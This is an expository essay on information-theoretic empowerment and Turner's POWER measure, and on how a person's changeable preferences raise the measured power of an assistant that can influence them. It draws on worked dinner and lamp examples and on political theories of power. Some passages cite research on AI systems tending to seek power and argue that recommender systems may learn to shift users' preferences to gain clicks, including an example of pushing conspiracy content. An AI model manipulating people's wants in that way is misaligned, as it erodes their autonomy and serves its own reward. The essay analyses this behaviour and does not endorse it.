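# Malleable human goals in option-based measures of power: whose power they count as

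## How option-based measures of power work

An option-based measure of power rates an agent by the range of outcomes it could bring about, whatever it wants. An agent here is anything that acts on its surroundings, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a computer program. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*. The car has more of this kind of power with a full tank than with an empty one because it can reach more places, regardless of where the driver wants to go. AI researchers use such measures to study when systems will tend to gather power, and as a goal for assistants that should leave people with more control.

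Option-based measures of power give odd results when an agent can change another person's mind. Suppose someone is easy to persuade. Each wish a persuader could plant in her counts as another outcome the persuader can reach, so the persuader's score is higher than it would be if she were stubborn. Her own score stays the same because she can still go to the same places and buy the same things. The scores therefore show a gain for the persuader and no loss for anyone, although most people would say the persuader has some power over her.

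### Counting outcomes in bits

In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) wanted one general signal of how good any creature's situation was, rather than a separate measure for each species and task. Sugar around a bacterium, rank in a troop of chimpanzees and money in a bank account all seemed to them to represent options. Players of the board game Othello had already found that having many moves available is an advantage. But counting moves is too crude, because two moves can lead to the same result and one move can lead to different results on different occasions. Information theory, Claude Shannon's mathematics of communication, handles both problems.

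Its basic quantity is entropy, written $H$, which expresses in bits how uncertain something is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, a choice among eight equally likely things has three bits, and a certainty has none. Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. For an action $A$ and the state $S$ that follows it,

$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A),$$

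where the last term is the uncertainty about the state that remains once the action is known. If the action settles the state, that term is zero and the mutual information is as large as the entropy of the state itself. If the action makes no difference, the two terms cancel.

Mutual information depends on how the sender behaves. Someone who only ever transmits the letter A conveys nothing, however good the telephone line. Channel capacity is a property of the line alone: keep fixed the probabilities with which each signal produces each output, try every possible way of mixing the signals, and take the highest mutual information that results. Empowerment is this capacity for the line that runs from an agent's actions to the later state:

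$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S).$$

The maximum runs over all probability distributions $p(a)$ on the actions, and $A$ may be a single move or a sequence of $n$ moves.

When every action has a certain result, the leftover uncertainty is zero and only $H(S)$ remains. The entropy of a state with $k$ possible values is greatest when all are equally likely, and it then equals $\log_2 k$. So an agent that can bring about any of $k$ distinct outcomes with certainty has an empowerment of $\log_2 k$ bits. The survey *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) illustrates this with a maze in which an agent can step north, south, east or west or stay put. In the open, one move can lead to five distinct outcomes, so the agent's empowerment is about 2.3 bits. In a dead end, three of the five actions run into a wall and have the same result as staying put, which leaves two outcomes and one bit.

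Noise lowers the figure. Suppose a lamp has a switch with two positions, and the lamp obeys the switch nine times in ten and does the opposite otherwise. Once you know the switch position, the uncertainty that remains about the lamp is that of a 90/10 gamble:

$$H(S \mid A) = -0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}.$$

The lamp's entropy is at most one bit, which it reaches when the user presses each position half the time. Subtracting the 0.47 bits of uncertainty left by the noise gives an empowerment of about 0.53 bits, so failing one time in ten removes nearly half of the user's control. A lamp that responded correctly only half the time would score zero, because the switch position would give no information about the light. When one position fails more often than the other, an even mix of actions is generally not the best, and the standard Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds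 the best mix by repeated adjustment.

This leaves open what counts as a different outcome. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning a page with the left hand or the right, which has the same result if you look only at the page but different results if you also look at the hands. They count outcomes as different if the agent's sensors can tell them apart. If you can make a particular neuron fire but never perceive the effect, it adds nothing to your score, even if a neurosurgeon could see it. Later work often uses the state of the world instead of the sensor reading. The formula works with either, or with any other description of the world a modeller chooses. A richer description can add distinctions between outcomes, and therefore options, but can't remove any.

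### POWER: the best result, averaged over goals

The other measure that matters here comes from work on whether advanced AI systems would tend to seek power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and write their version of it in capitals, POWER. Their setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. A reward function $R$ gives every state a number, and stands for a goal. A discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The optimal value $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the largest discounted total that an agent could collect from state $s$ if $R$ were its goal. Then, for a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over reward functions,

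$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

The formula averages over randomly drawn goals. For each goal, it takes the highest discounted total reward an agent could get from the present state, then subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for that state, because the agent is already there and cannot change it. The factor in front turns the discounted total into a reward per step. The weights $\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$ add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so without this factor the total would typically grow without limit as $\gamma$ approached 1.

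A simple case gives a formula that is easy to remember. Let an agent move in one step to any of $k$ end states and remain there for good, and let the reward of each be an independent draw, uniform between 0 and 1. For any given draw the agent's best course is to go to the end state with the highest reward, so POWER is the average size of the largest of $k$ draws. The largest is below some number $x$ only if all $k$ are, which happens with probability $x^k$. Hence

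$$\mathbb{E}[\max] = \int_0^1 \left(1 - x^k\right)dx = 1 - \frac{1}{k+1} = \frac{k}{k+1}.$$

Turner and colleagues report a value of 1/2 for a state the agent cannot leave and 2/3 for a state from which it can settle in either of two places. If reaching those places takes several steps, the same result holds in the limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, where the rewards along the way no longer affect the value.

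| Certain outcomes within reach | Empowerment (bits) | POWER (uniform rewards) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.94 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 0.999 |

The two measures rank these cases in the same order but space them very differently. Empowerment gains one bit each time the number of options doubles and has no upper limit. POWER starts at 1/2, the average for an agent with no choice, and approaches 1 as options are added. The second option adds 1/6, while the tenth adds only 1/110. For the unreliable lamp, POWER is 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.63, since the user gets the better of the two states nine times in ten and the worse one otherwise. The faulty switch therefore adds 80% as much POWER as a perfect one would, but only 53% as much empowerment. The choice of measure can thus change how two people's gains and losses compare, even when both measures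 agree about who has more power.

Turner and colleagues give two reasons for preferring their measure to empowerment. First, empowerment needs an arbitrary horizon $n$, and in one of their examples the score for the same state keeps changing with whether $n$ is odd or even. Second, two states can have equal empowerment at every horizon even though only one of them lets the agent choose an intermediate stop and a final stop independently. They acknowledge that counting whole paths instead of endpoints would fix the second problem. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) count whole paths in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, and also let each action respond to what has happened so far.

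POWER also depends on the choice of goal distribution. If every goal in the distribution rewards only being switched off, being switched off has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues address this by shuffling which states receive which rewards. When one state's options include a copy of another's, the state with more options has higher POWER under at least as many of the shuffled distributions as the other state does. This supports claims about most distributions, but it doesn't identify the right distribution for any particular person.

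An optimal value also doesn't measure what an agent knows how to do. Some lottery number would win, so under the definition a ticket buyer has the power to win. An appendix to the same paper therefore defines POWER relative to the best plan the agent has worked out. It gives an environment with five end states, two of which the agent can reach only by finding a single action among an astronomical number. With uniform rewards, an agent acting blindly scores 1/2, one that has found the three easy end states scores 3/4, and one that knows everything scores 5/6. A persuader who doesn't know which words would work is in the same position as the ticket buyer.

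### Actions set by hand, and wants left out

Both measures depend on what would follow from an action if the agent took it, not on whether the agent would take it. There is a technical reason for this in the case of empowerment. Mutual information is symmetric and does not distinguish causation from correlation. People carry umbrellas when it is going to rain, so umbrellas and wet streets share information even though umbrellas do not cause rain. Salge and colleagues therefore define the channel by intervention. The modeller sets the action from outside and records what happens next, which cuts any link between the agent's circumstances and its choice. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, compare this to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains.

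The distribution of actions that achieves the maximum is therefore a device for scoring the state, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call it, and not a forecast of behaviour. Suppose the owner of the lamp dislikes the dark and always presses "on". The mutual information between her presses and the light is zero, because her presses never vary. If she pressed "on" nine times in ten, it would be about 0.21 bits. In both cases her empowerment is 0.53 bits, which measures her capacity, or what her actions could determine if she chose them freely. The smaller numbers measure her exercised control, or what her actions determine given how she in fact chooses. POWER separates the two slightly differently. It assumes a motive behind each action, but the motive comes from the randomly drawn goal, and the owner's real liking for light plays no part.

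A habit, a promise or a sales pitch can therefore change everything someone does without changing her score, as long as her actions would still have the same effects if she took them. Abel and colleagues separately define an agent's plasticity as how strongly its choices respond to what it observes.

The agent's wants also play no part in how these measures weight outcomes. Empowerment has no variable for goals, and POWER averages over whatever goals the distribution contains. A measure can have this omission without the first. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025), for instance, scores AI agents built on language models by "effective empowerment", an average of mutual information over the states that the agent meets under its own policy. This measures the control an agent exercises, but it still doesn't account for which outcomes the agent prefers.

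Empowerment ignores what an agent wants, so it can count useless abilities as power, as Klyubin and colleagues noted in 2005. A creature living in total darkness scores higher if it can produce a flash and see it, even if the flash is of no use to it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove more generally that an interface offering endless influence over things irrelevant to every goal a person might hold can have higher empowerment than one that lets her attain all of those goals. A control panel with 1,024 settings for the colour of a status light gives ten bits of empowerment, while one with four buttons that each do something she might want gives two. POWER has the same flaw if its reward distribution is as likely to reward the colours as anything else.

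### Assistants that enlarge a person's options

Designers accepted that drawback because they wanted a target that requires no knowledge of anyone's goals. Klyubin and colleagues complained that engineers had to invent and adjust a new utility function for every task. The problem is worse for machines that help people, because the goal is in someone else's head. An assistant that guesses the goal from behaviour can guess wrong, or the true goal may not be on its list of candidates. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes a measure that adds up how reliably a person would attain each of many possible goals. It also does not let the AI system learn the person's actual goals, partly because human preferences change.

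*AvE* (assistance via empowerment; Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into a training objective. The assistant receives its ordinary reward, for things like avoiding collisions, plus a term proportional to the person's empowerment. In one example, a robot controls four doors. Door A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C, so opening either would not increase the person's empowerment. The robot opens B and C without needing to know which room the person is heading for.

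To test this, they simulated a person walking greedily towards a goal on a grid, with heavy blocks in the way that only the assistant could move. They compared their method with an assistant that infers the goal, over 100 trials with random goals. With the person boxed in at the centre of the grid, the inferring assistant succeeded every time when it had to choose between two candidate goals, one of them correct, and the person needed 2.6 steps on average. Its success rate fell to 50% when every square was a candidate, and to 55% when the true goal was missing from the short list. The assistant that maximised empowerment succeeded in every trial, but the person took a longer route, 4.8 steps on average. When inference failed, the assistant had typically put a block on the real goal. The person would then stop next to it and wait, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so the block stayed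 there.

Exact empowerment takes a lot of computation for anything much larger than a grid. For a study with human players steering a simulated moon lander, Du and colleagues replaced it with a rough substitute, the spread of the end states that random simulated actions produce. The assistant learned to steady the craft, and the players landed successfully more often. This is decent evidence that the objective can help when the goal is hard to guess, but weaker evidence about empowerment itself, because the players never had an assistant trained on the exact measure.

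More recently, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the objective to language models. Its method, Empower, trains a coding assistant using only text that people have already written. Where the next stretch of text is predictable, the writer's decision there carries little information, so the writer gives up little control by letting an assistant write it. The method uses a language model to estimate how likely each possible completion is, and takes the longest one whose cumulative likelihood stays above a threshold. The assistant learns to write that much and then stop, so it handles boilerplate and leaves design decisions to the programmer. This calculation is only loosely linked to the formal measure, since it gives an approximate upper bound on the empowerment of a completion, and only under certain assumptions.

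According to the abstract of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, participants in an 18-person study preferred this assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the time and accepted its suggestions at a 31% higher rate. These are reasonable signs of a useful tool, but the sample was small, and they do not show that the programmers ended up with more control over the result.

In the grid experiment, each simulated person had one goal per trial, and the assistant could not change that goal by moving blocks. But people who use a coding assistant read what it proposes, and may come to want something different from what they had planned to write.

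## What changes when preferences become part of the state

To compute empowerment or POWER, a modeller first has to decide which features of the world make up the state. Most models use physical features, such as where an agent is standing and which doors are open. Neither formula rules out adding a preference variable, which records what a person currently wants, and treating it like the position of a door.

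*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the choice of variables explicit. Each agent has a "sensor" that picks out the parts of the future state the agent seeks to control, and the agent's empowerment covers only those parts. If the sensor lets everything through, the result is ordinary empowerment over the whole state.

The choice of what to count as part of the state can change a score without changing anything in the world. Salge and colleagues describe a grid with a box in the middle and an agent that takes five steps. If the agent can push the box but only the agent's position counts, every square has the same empowerment, as if the box weren't there. When the box's position also counts, squares near it have higher empowerment, because two routes to the same square can leave the box in different places. If the box is too heavy to push, it lowers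 the empowerment of nearby squares by blocking the way, and counting its position makes no difference.

A person's goals are malleable if somebody's actions can change them within the period the model covers, and firm otherwise. Adding a firm preference to the state gives no one more options, as with the heavy box. A malleable preference is like the light box, except that once changed, it goes on to affect what its owner does.

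In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) add a quantity $\theta$ to a Markov decision process. This is the person's "cognitive state", which includes anything that affects how she evaluates events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition probabilities give the next $\theta$ as well as the next physical state, and both can depend on what an AI system does. Carroll and colleagues keep $\theta$ separate from the state, and note that including it wouldn't settle which of a person's successive preferences an AI system should serve. Including it would affect option-based measures, though, because these count distinct states.

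### Two dishes and a changeable taste

We can work out every score by hand in a small example. There are two dishes, A and B, and a person who initially prefers A. In step one, an assistant says "A", says "B" or stays silent. In the same step, the person can cultivate a taste for A or for B, perhaps by reading about the dish. In step two, she picks a dish, normally the one she prefers by then.

If she is firm, her taste stays at A whatever happens in step one. If she is malleable, her taste becomes the one the assistant stated or, if the assistant was silent, the one she cultivated. The outcome is the final pair (dish, taste), so (A, B) means she eats A but likes B.

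To score either the person or the assistant, a modeller has to treat the other as part of the environment. Abel and colleagues point out that agent and environment are interchangeable in their definitions, so two poker players are each other's environment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' formula for a person's empowerment likewise averages the robot's behaviour into the probabilities of what happens next. In the example, the assistant's and the person's scores therefore each depend on the other's habits.

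This calculation of the assistant's power assumes that the person cultivates the taste she already has and always eats what she likes. If she is firm, all three messages lead to (A, A), so the assistant can bring about one outcome and has $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits. If she is malleable, "A" and silence both lead to (A, A), while "B" leads to (B, B), so the assistant can bring about two outcomes and has $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. It can't bring about (A, B) or (B, A), because she never eats a dish she doesn't like.

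Two of the assistant's three messages have the same result here, so choosing evenly among the three doesn't maximize mutual information. It would produce (A, A) two-thirds of the time and give about 0.92 bits. The assistant reaches 1 bit by saying "B" half the time and dividing the other half between "A" and silence in any proportion. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives a more extreme example, in which 99 of an agent's 100 actions lead to one state and the last leads to another. Choosing evenly among the actions gives only about 0.08 bits, although the agent can choose freely between the two states and so has 1 bit of empowerment.

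What the person would have cultivated on her own matters little. If she tossed a coin to decide, the result of the assistant's silence would be unpredictable, but the assistant could still get its full bit by using only "A" and "B".

For the person's own score, the modeller sets her actions from outside, as with the lamp owner who always pressed "on". She therefore counts as able to pick a dish she doesn't like. If she is firm, her taste is A and she can have either dish, which gives two outcomes, or 1 bit. If she is malleable and the assistant is silent, she can choose her taste in step one and her dish in step two, which gives $2 \times 2 = 4$ outcomes, or 2 bits. Two of the four are dinners she wouldn't enjoy, but the measure weights all four equally.

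If the assistant always speaks, her taste is whatever it names, regardless of what she cultivates. She can still choose her dish freely, so her score is 1 bit. Her score is the same if the assistant varies what it says, because a taste that changes for reasons unrelated to her actions carries no information about them.

An assistant that speaks only some of the time leaves her with a score in between. Suppose it says "A" on half of all evenings, at random, and is otherwise silent. When she cultivates A, she ends up liking A, but when she cultivates B, she ends up liking B only half the time. Her score is highest if she cultivates B two times in five, so that she ends up liking B one time in five. The uncertainty about her taste is then about 0.72 bits, and 0.40 bits of that remain once her action is known, so her control over her taste is about 0.32 bits. Adding her control over the dish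 brings her score to about 1.32 bits.

The POWER calculation gives each of the four pairs its own reward, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and assumes that the final pair lasts, so rewards along the way don't matter. The formula $k/(k+1)$ then applies. The assistant has a POWER of 1/2 with a firm person and 2/3 with a malleable one. The person has 2/3 if she is firm. If she is malleable, she has 4/5 when the assistant is silent and 2/3 when it always speaks.

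If the state records only the dish and not the person's taste, the assistant has the same power as before. It has 0 bits with a firm person, whose dinner it can't change, and 1 bit with a malleable person, whose dinner it can. The person has 1 bit in every case, because she can always pick either dish.

| Who is scored | Final pairs (dish, taste) within reach | Bits over the pair | POWER over the pair | Bits over the dish alone |
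|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant, with a firm person | (A, A) | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Assistant, with a malleable person | (A, A), (B, B) | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Firm person | (A, A), (B, A) | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Malleable person, silent assistant | all four | 2 | 4/5 | 1 |
| Malleable person, assistant always speaks | either dish, with the taste the assistant named | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |

Adding the person's taste to the state changes the bits in only one row of the table, the one where she is malleable and left alone. She gains one bit there because she can now choose what to like. The assistant's score is the same with or without the preference variable, so its credit for influencing her doesn't depend on the modeller including her taste in the state.

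### Taste as an outcome and taste as a cause

The assistant keeps its bit because taste has two roles in the example. When the modeller lists taste in the state, it is itself an outcome, so changing it counts as a result whatever follows. Whether or not the modeller lists it, taste also affects what the person does, because she picks the dish she likes.

It's hard to tell these roles apart in the main example, because the dish and the taste always change together. We can tell them apart if the kitchen stops taking orders and serves A every night. The assistant then has no influence over dinner, but if the person is malleable, it still affects whether she wants that dinner: "A" leads to (A, A) and "B" leads to (A, B). If we count the dish and the taste together, the assistant has two outcomes, 1 bit and a POWER of 2/3, as before. If we count only the dish, it has one outcome, 0 bits and a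 POWER of 1/2. The difference comes entirely from counting her taste as an outcome.

In this kitchen, the person's own score is 1 bit if the assistant is silent, because she can still cultivate a taste. It falls to zero if the assistant always speaks.

An example from Carroll and colleagues has the same structure as the fixed kitchen. An AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural way of thinking. The model has only one physical state, so only Bob's cognitive state can change. The system would have 0 bits of empowerment over the physical state, but 1 bit if Bob's cognitive state counted too.

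One argument against counting this extra bit is that it looks like useless influence, such as control over the colour of a status light. Adding a variable to the state can inflate someone's score if nothing depends on that variable, and in the fixed kitchen no dinner depends on taste.

But people care about their own tastes, while few care about the colour of a status light. Someone who comes to dislike the only dinner available has lost something, and a score based on dishes can't reflect that loss. People also have goals about their tastes, such as learning to enjoy vegetables or no longer wanting cigarettes. POWER can only average over goals that can be defined on the state. If the state contains only the dish, every reward function gives that dish the same reward whether or not the person enjoys it.

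Ruiz-Serra and colleagues run into the same limit with the goal "eat an apple after finishing the coffee", which is a set of states only if the state records what happened earlier. In the dinner example, the state would have to record her starting taste as well as her final one to represent a goal such as "eat what I liked at the start of the evening".

These reasons favour counting the bit as influence, but they don't show that the influence is bad. Carroll and colleagues observe that the same influence can seem desirable if they keep the mathematics of Bob's case but change the story. Likewise, the bit in the fixed kitchen would be there whether the assistant were helping someone to like the only food that was good for her or teaching her to resent it.

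By contrast, when taste is a cause, it affects measured influence even if the modeller leaves it out of the state. In the ordinary kitchen, where the person orders what she likes, a modeller who has never thought about taste might record only what the assistant says and which dish arrives. If the person is malleable, "B" is followed by B, and "A" or silence is followed by A, so the records show 1 bit of influence over dishes. Her taste isn't in the records, but it is still part of the environment, in the step that turns a message into an order.

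Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning (training by reward) generally take engagement, such as clicks, as their reward, and their designers don't have to describe users' preferences at all. Carroll and colleagues argue that such a system must still implicitly model how users' preferences change if it is to maximise its reward. It may also learn that changing what users like leads to more clicks later. So leaving preferences out of the state doesn't prevent a system from influencing them, and that influence still affects the system's score if the preferences affect something the score measures.

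How much of the assistant's influence shows up in the choice of dish depends on how closely the person's behaviour follows her taste. Suppose she picks the dish she likes nine times in ten and the other dish otherwise. Each message then leads to the matching dish 90% of the time, so by the same calculation as for the unreliable lamp, the assistant has about 0.53 bits over dishes. It still has 1 bit over the pair of taste and dish, because its message completely determines her taste. If she chose her dinner by tossing a coin, the assistant would have no influence over the dish.

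| How a malleable person's dinner depends on her taste | Assistant's bits over the pair | Assistant's bits over the dish alone |
|---|---|---|
| She always picks the dish she likes | 1 | 1 |
| She picks it nine times in ten | 1 | 0.53 |
| She tosses a coin | 1 | 0 |
| The kitchen always serves A | 1 | 0 |

Abel and colleagues face a similar choice with plasticity, which they define only in terms of an agent's behaviour. They note that a simple variation could instead measure the effect on the agent's policy, memory or other internal state, with largely the same formal results. In the fixed kitchen, the person never gets to act on her taste, so her plasticity would be zero if measured by behaviour but could be 1 bit if measured by internal state. Neuroscientists usually use the term in the internal sense, for changes in neurons.

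The scores for dishes also treat the person inconsistently. Her own score assumes she is free to pick either dish, while the assistant's score assumes she reliably picks the one she likes. Each calculation is correct on its own terms, and they give her and the assistant 1 bit each over the same dish. The dish has only two possible values, so their joint capacity, the most information that both sets of actions together can carry into it, is also 1 bit. Her exercised control is a separate figure. If the modeller treated her as equally likely to pick either dish when scoring the assistant, the result would be the coin-toss row of the table. The assistant would then have no influence over dinner, because her choice would no longer depend on what she likes.

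### How much of a person's mind to include

Including taste in the state captures influence that behaviour doesn't reveal, but it also makes the score depend on how finely the modeller describes taste. Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, note that the rate of empowerment can't exceed $\log_2$ of the number of states. If the only states are two dishes, the limit is 1 bit. Adding a taste with two values makes four states and raises the limit to 2 bits, so a two-valued variable can never add more than 1 bit.

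Recording taste on a finer scale can raise the assistant's score further. Suppose the modeller records how strongly the person likes B on a five-level scale, and the assistant has a message that would produce each level. In the fixed kitchen, the assistant's score rises from 1 bit to $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3 bits. With 1,024 distinguishable levels and enough messages, it would be 10 bits, though dinner is still A every night. The person need not change between these models, since the assistant could have been producing the finer levels all along. The score rises because the modeller treats more differences as separate outcomes.

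It is also unclear how much of the person's mind the state should include. She probably remembers what the assistant said, and memory is as much a part of her mind as taste. If the state records whether she heard "A", "B" or nothing, the assistant can reach three distinct outcomes and scores $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. The score is the same whether she is malleable or firm, because a firm person still remembers the message she ignores. The original table gave the assistant 0 bits for a firm person and 1 bit for a malleable one. Describing the person more completely removes that difference, which the example was meant to measure.

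Salge and colleagues call the general version of this problem the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". If an agent could sense every action it had ever taken, each sequence of actions would lead to a different sensor reading. Its empowerment would then be at the maximum everywhere, so the score could not be used to tell good situations from bad ones. They conclude that a useful score needs limits on what the agent can sense and do. How to choose the right limits was still an open question when they wrote.

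For influence over people, then, a modeller can't avoid choosing variables by including everything. A reasonable rule is to include a variable if the person could have goals about it, or if it affects something she could have goals about. Taste easily meets this rule. Merely having heard a message usually doesn't, although it might if the message were an insult or a secret. The rule doesn't settle how many levels each variable should have. The dish-only score helps here because it doesn't depend on how many shades of taste the modeller distinguishes, and comparing it with the score for dish and taste together shows how much of the assistant's influence extends to the dish.

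A modeller also has to decide what to record about the person at the start of the evening. The scores so far assume that the person is definitely firm or definitely malleable. Suppose instead that half of all people are firm, half are malleable, and the assistant can't tell which is which. Saying "A" leaves everyone liking A, while saying "B" makes half the people who hear it like B. The calculation is the same as for the person whose efforts to like B succeeded half the time, and it gives the assistant about 0.32 bits. An assistant that could recognise malleable people would have 1 bit with them and 0 bits with firm people, for an average of 0.5. The result fits a general rule that Salge and colleagues report: an agent's empowerment is never higher when it can't tell what state the world is in than when it can. In this example, knowing who is easy to persuade adds an average of about 0.18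 bits per person.

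## Malleable goals as options for the influencer

In the dinner example, the assistant scores a bit when the person's taste is malleable and nothing when it is firm. The argument for calling that bit power has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent's power is its ability to bring about outcomes.
2. What another person does is an outcome.
3. Changing what she wants changes what she does.
4. So an agent that can change what she wants has power it would lack if her goals were firm.

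The political theorist Brian Barry also defined power by outcomes. Lukes and Haglund explain in *Power and Luck* (2005) that he saw it as the ability to change outcomes in the direction one wants. He separated power from luck, the chance of getting what you want without trying. A campaigner who wants a library in a town that was going to build one anyway is lucky. His power depends on how much opposition he could overcome if the town were against him. He could overcome more if the townspeople were easy to persuade, so Barry's definition also gives him more power when other people's goals are malleable. Unlike empowerment, though, it depends on what the campaigner wants.

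A person's conduct can be her own doing and also an outcome of someone else's action. For this argument, an outcome is only something that would have been different if the influencer had acted differently. A person can decide freely and still decide differently after hearing a good speech, so the speaker can get some credit for a decision that she made herself.

Whether changing what someone wants also changes what they do is an empirical question. A voter may come to like a candidate and still stay at home on election day. When behavior doesn't change, as in the kitchen that always serves A, the influencer gets credit only if a state of mind also counts as an outcome. The philosopher Rainer Forst accepts that it does. His definition of power, which *A Broad Definition of Agential Power* examines, covers getting someone to think something she wouldn't otherwise have thought, as well as getting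 her to do something. In *Power, Soft or Deep?*, Baumann and Cramer treat power over another person's will as an important form that theorists have neglected. They find Joseph Nye's concept of soft power too confused to be much use, but believe he was trying to describe this form of power.

### Lukes on shaping what people want

The political theorist Steven Lukes, in *Power* (1974), made the best-known case that shaping what people want is a form of power. He was criticising research such as Robert Dahl's study of New Haven, which examined who prevailed in decisions about urban redevelopment, public education and political nominations, and found that different people prevailed on different issues. Lukes objected that this method can't detect power that stops a dispute from starting. If a political system leads people not to want what would benefit them, they make no demands, so nobody has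 to defeat them and studying decisions won't reveal the system's power over them.

Lukes's definition is narrower than the option-based one. He says A exercises power over B when A affects B in a way contrary to B's interests, and he calls the effect influence if their interests don't conflict. A teacher who gets pupils to enjoy chemistry influences them, while a tobacco company that gets the same pupils to enjoy smoking exercises power over them. Their empowerment would be equal if their methods were equally reliable. Lukes supports paying attention to the ability to change wants, but his "power over" also requires a judgement about the person's interests, which a count of outcomes doesn't include.

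The main objection to his view is that we can't tell what people would otherwise have wanted. Nelson Polsby argued that for every event there are infinitely many things that didn't happen, and that outsiders shouldn't pick out some of them as important when the people concerned don't. Raymond Wolfinger considered a researcher who starts from a theory of what people would do if left to themselves. If they do something else, either somebody exercised power over them or the theory is wrong, and Wolfinger saw no way to tell which.

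Lukes replied that power may have been exercised even when this is difficult to prove. He also held that identifying B's real interests is up to B, choosing under "conditions of relative autonomy" and independently of A's power, for instance through democratic participation. This settles who decides, but an observer still has to find a time when B chose independently, and there may be no such time if B grew up under A's influence.

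The objection is weaker against an option-based score, because the modeller doesn't need to know which wants are really the person's own. The score depends only on how her wants or conduct differ between one message, another message and silence. Researchers can measure this for a single conversation by randomly assigning people to a persuader or to a chat about something else.

The score also ignores how a message works. Lukes answered "both yes and no" to the question of whether rational persuasion is a form of power, and saw no way to resolve it. The speaker causes the listener to think something new, but the listener accepts the speaker's reasons for herself, so the reasons seem to change her mind. An option-based measure counts rational persuasion in full, since good reasons and tricks have the same capacity if they change minds equally often.

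### Influence through goals a person already has

An influencer can sometimes use goals a person already has. In *Some Issues on Power Cognitive Foundation, Complex Dynamics, Social Functions*, Castelfranchi (2015) analyses how an agent's own powers give it power over others, and so the power to influence them, through their goals. If a farmer can't bring in her harvest without a neighbour's tractor, the neighbour can get her to work for him in return for lending it, because her goal depends on him. Castelfranchi also argues that agents can transfer and accumulate powers, and that the natural trend is towards inequality.

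Persuasion can also work through a person's existing goals. Suppose a voter wants lower taxes, and a politician convinces her that electing him is the only way to get them. She now intends to vote for him, but she still wants lower taxes. A modeller whose preference variable records voting intentions would call her malleable, while one who records only her ultimate goals would call her firm. The politician's influence over her vote is the same in both models.

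A modeller therefore can't attribute an influencer's whole score to malleable goals, but can find the part that comes from them by calculating the influencer's capacity twice, once letting the person's ultimate goals change and once holding them fixed. The politician's capacity over this voter would be the same both times, because he changed only her beliefs about how to get what she wanted.

### Measuring one agent's influence on another

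Transfer empowerment is a version of empowerment that measures one agent's influence on another. It is the channel capacity from the actions of an influencer $k$ to the later state of another agent $j$, given the present situation $s_t$:

$$\mathfrak{E}^{\,k\to j} = \max_{p(a^k)} I(A^k_t; S^j_{t+1} \mid s_t).$$

Salge and Polani's 2017 version takes $S^j$ to be the other agent's sensor state, or what it perceives. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (Guckelsberger et al., 2018) uses this version alongside ordinary empowerment to control hostile characters in computer games. These characters act to increase their own empowerment and reduce the player's.

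*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (2020) replaces the sensor state with the other agent's later action. An influencer can change what someone perceives by changing her surroundings, whatever she does in response. Influence on her actions usually has to pass through what she perceives and how she responds, so the channel capacity from the influencer's actions to hers covers only influence on her decisions. *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions* (2022) uses the action version as a reward when training agents to cooperate, so that when one agent changes its behaviour, its partner reliably adapts.

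Neither version picks out changes in what someone wants. A third version could do this by measuring the capacity to her preference variable. The three versions give different answers in ordinary cases:

| What the influencer can choose | Affects what she perceives | Affects what she does | Affects what she wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| The music in a waiting room where she has to sit | Yes | No | No |
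| Whether to tell her that a bridge on her route has closed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Whether to talk her into staying at home | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whether to put her off the only dish on offer, which she will eat anyway | Yes | No | Yes |

Transfer empowerment is a capacity, so it includes influence that the agent never uses. In 2019, Jaques and co-authors instead rewarded agents for the influence their actions actually had on other agents' actions. A persuader that always sends the same message would earn none of this reward, for the same reason that the lamp owner's exercised control is zero, but it could still have a large transfer empowerment.

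Abel and colleagues give the clearest formal reason for crediting the influencer. They prove that an agent's plasticity, the information that flows from its observations to its later actions, equals its environment's empowerment. If a persuader were someone's entire environment, the persuader's empowerment would equal that person's plasticity, so the more her behaviour could be shaped, the more empowered the persuader would be.

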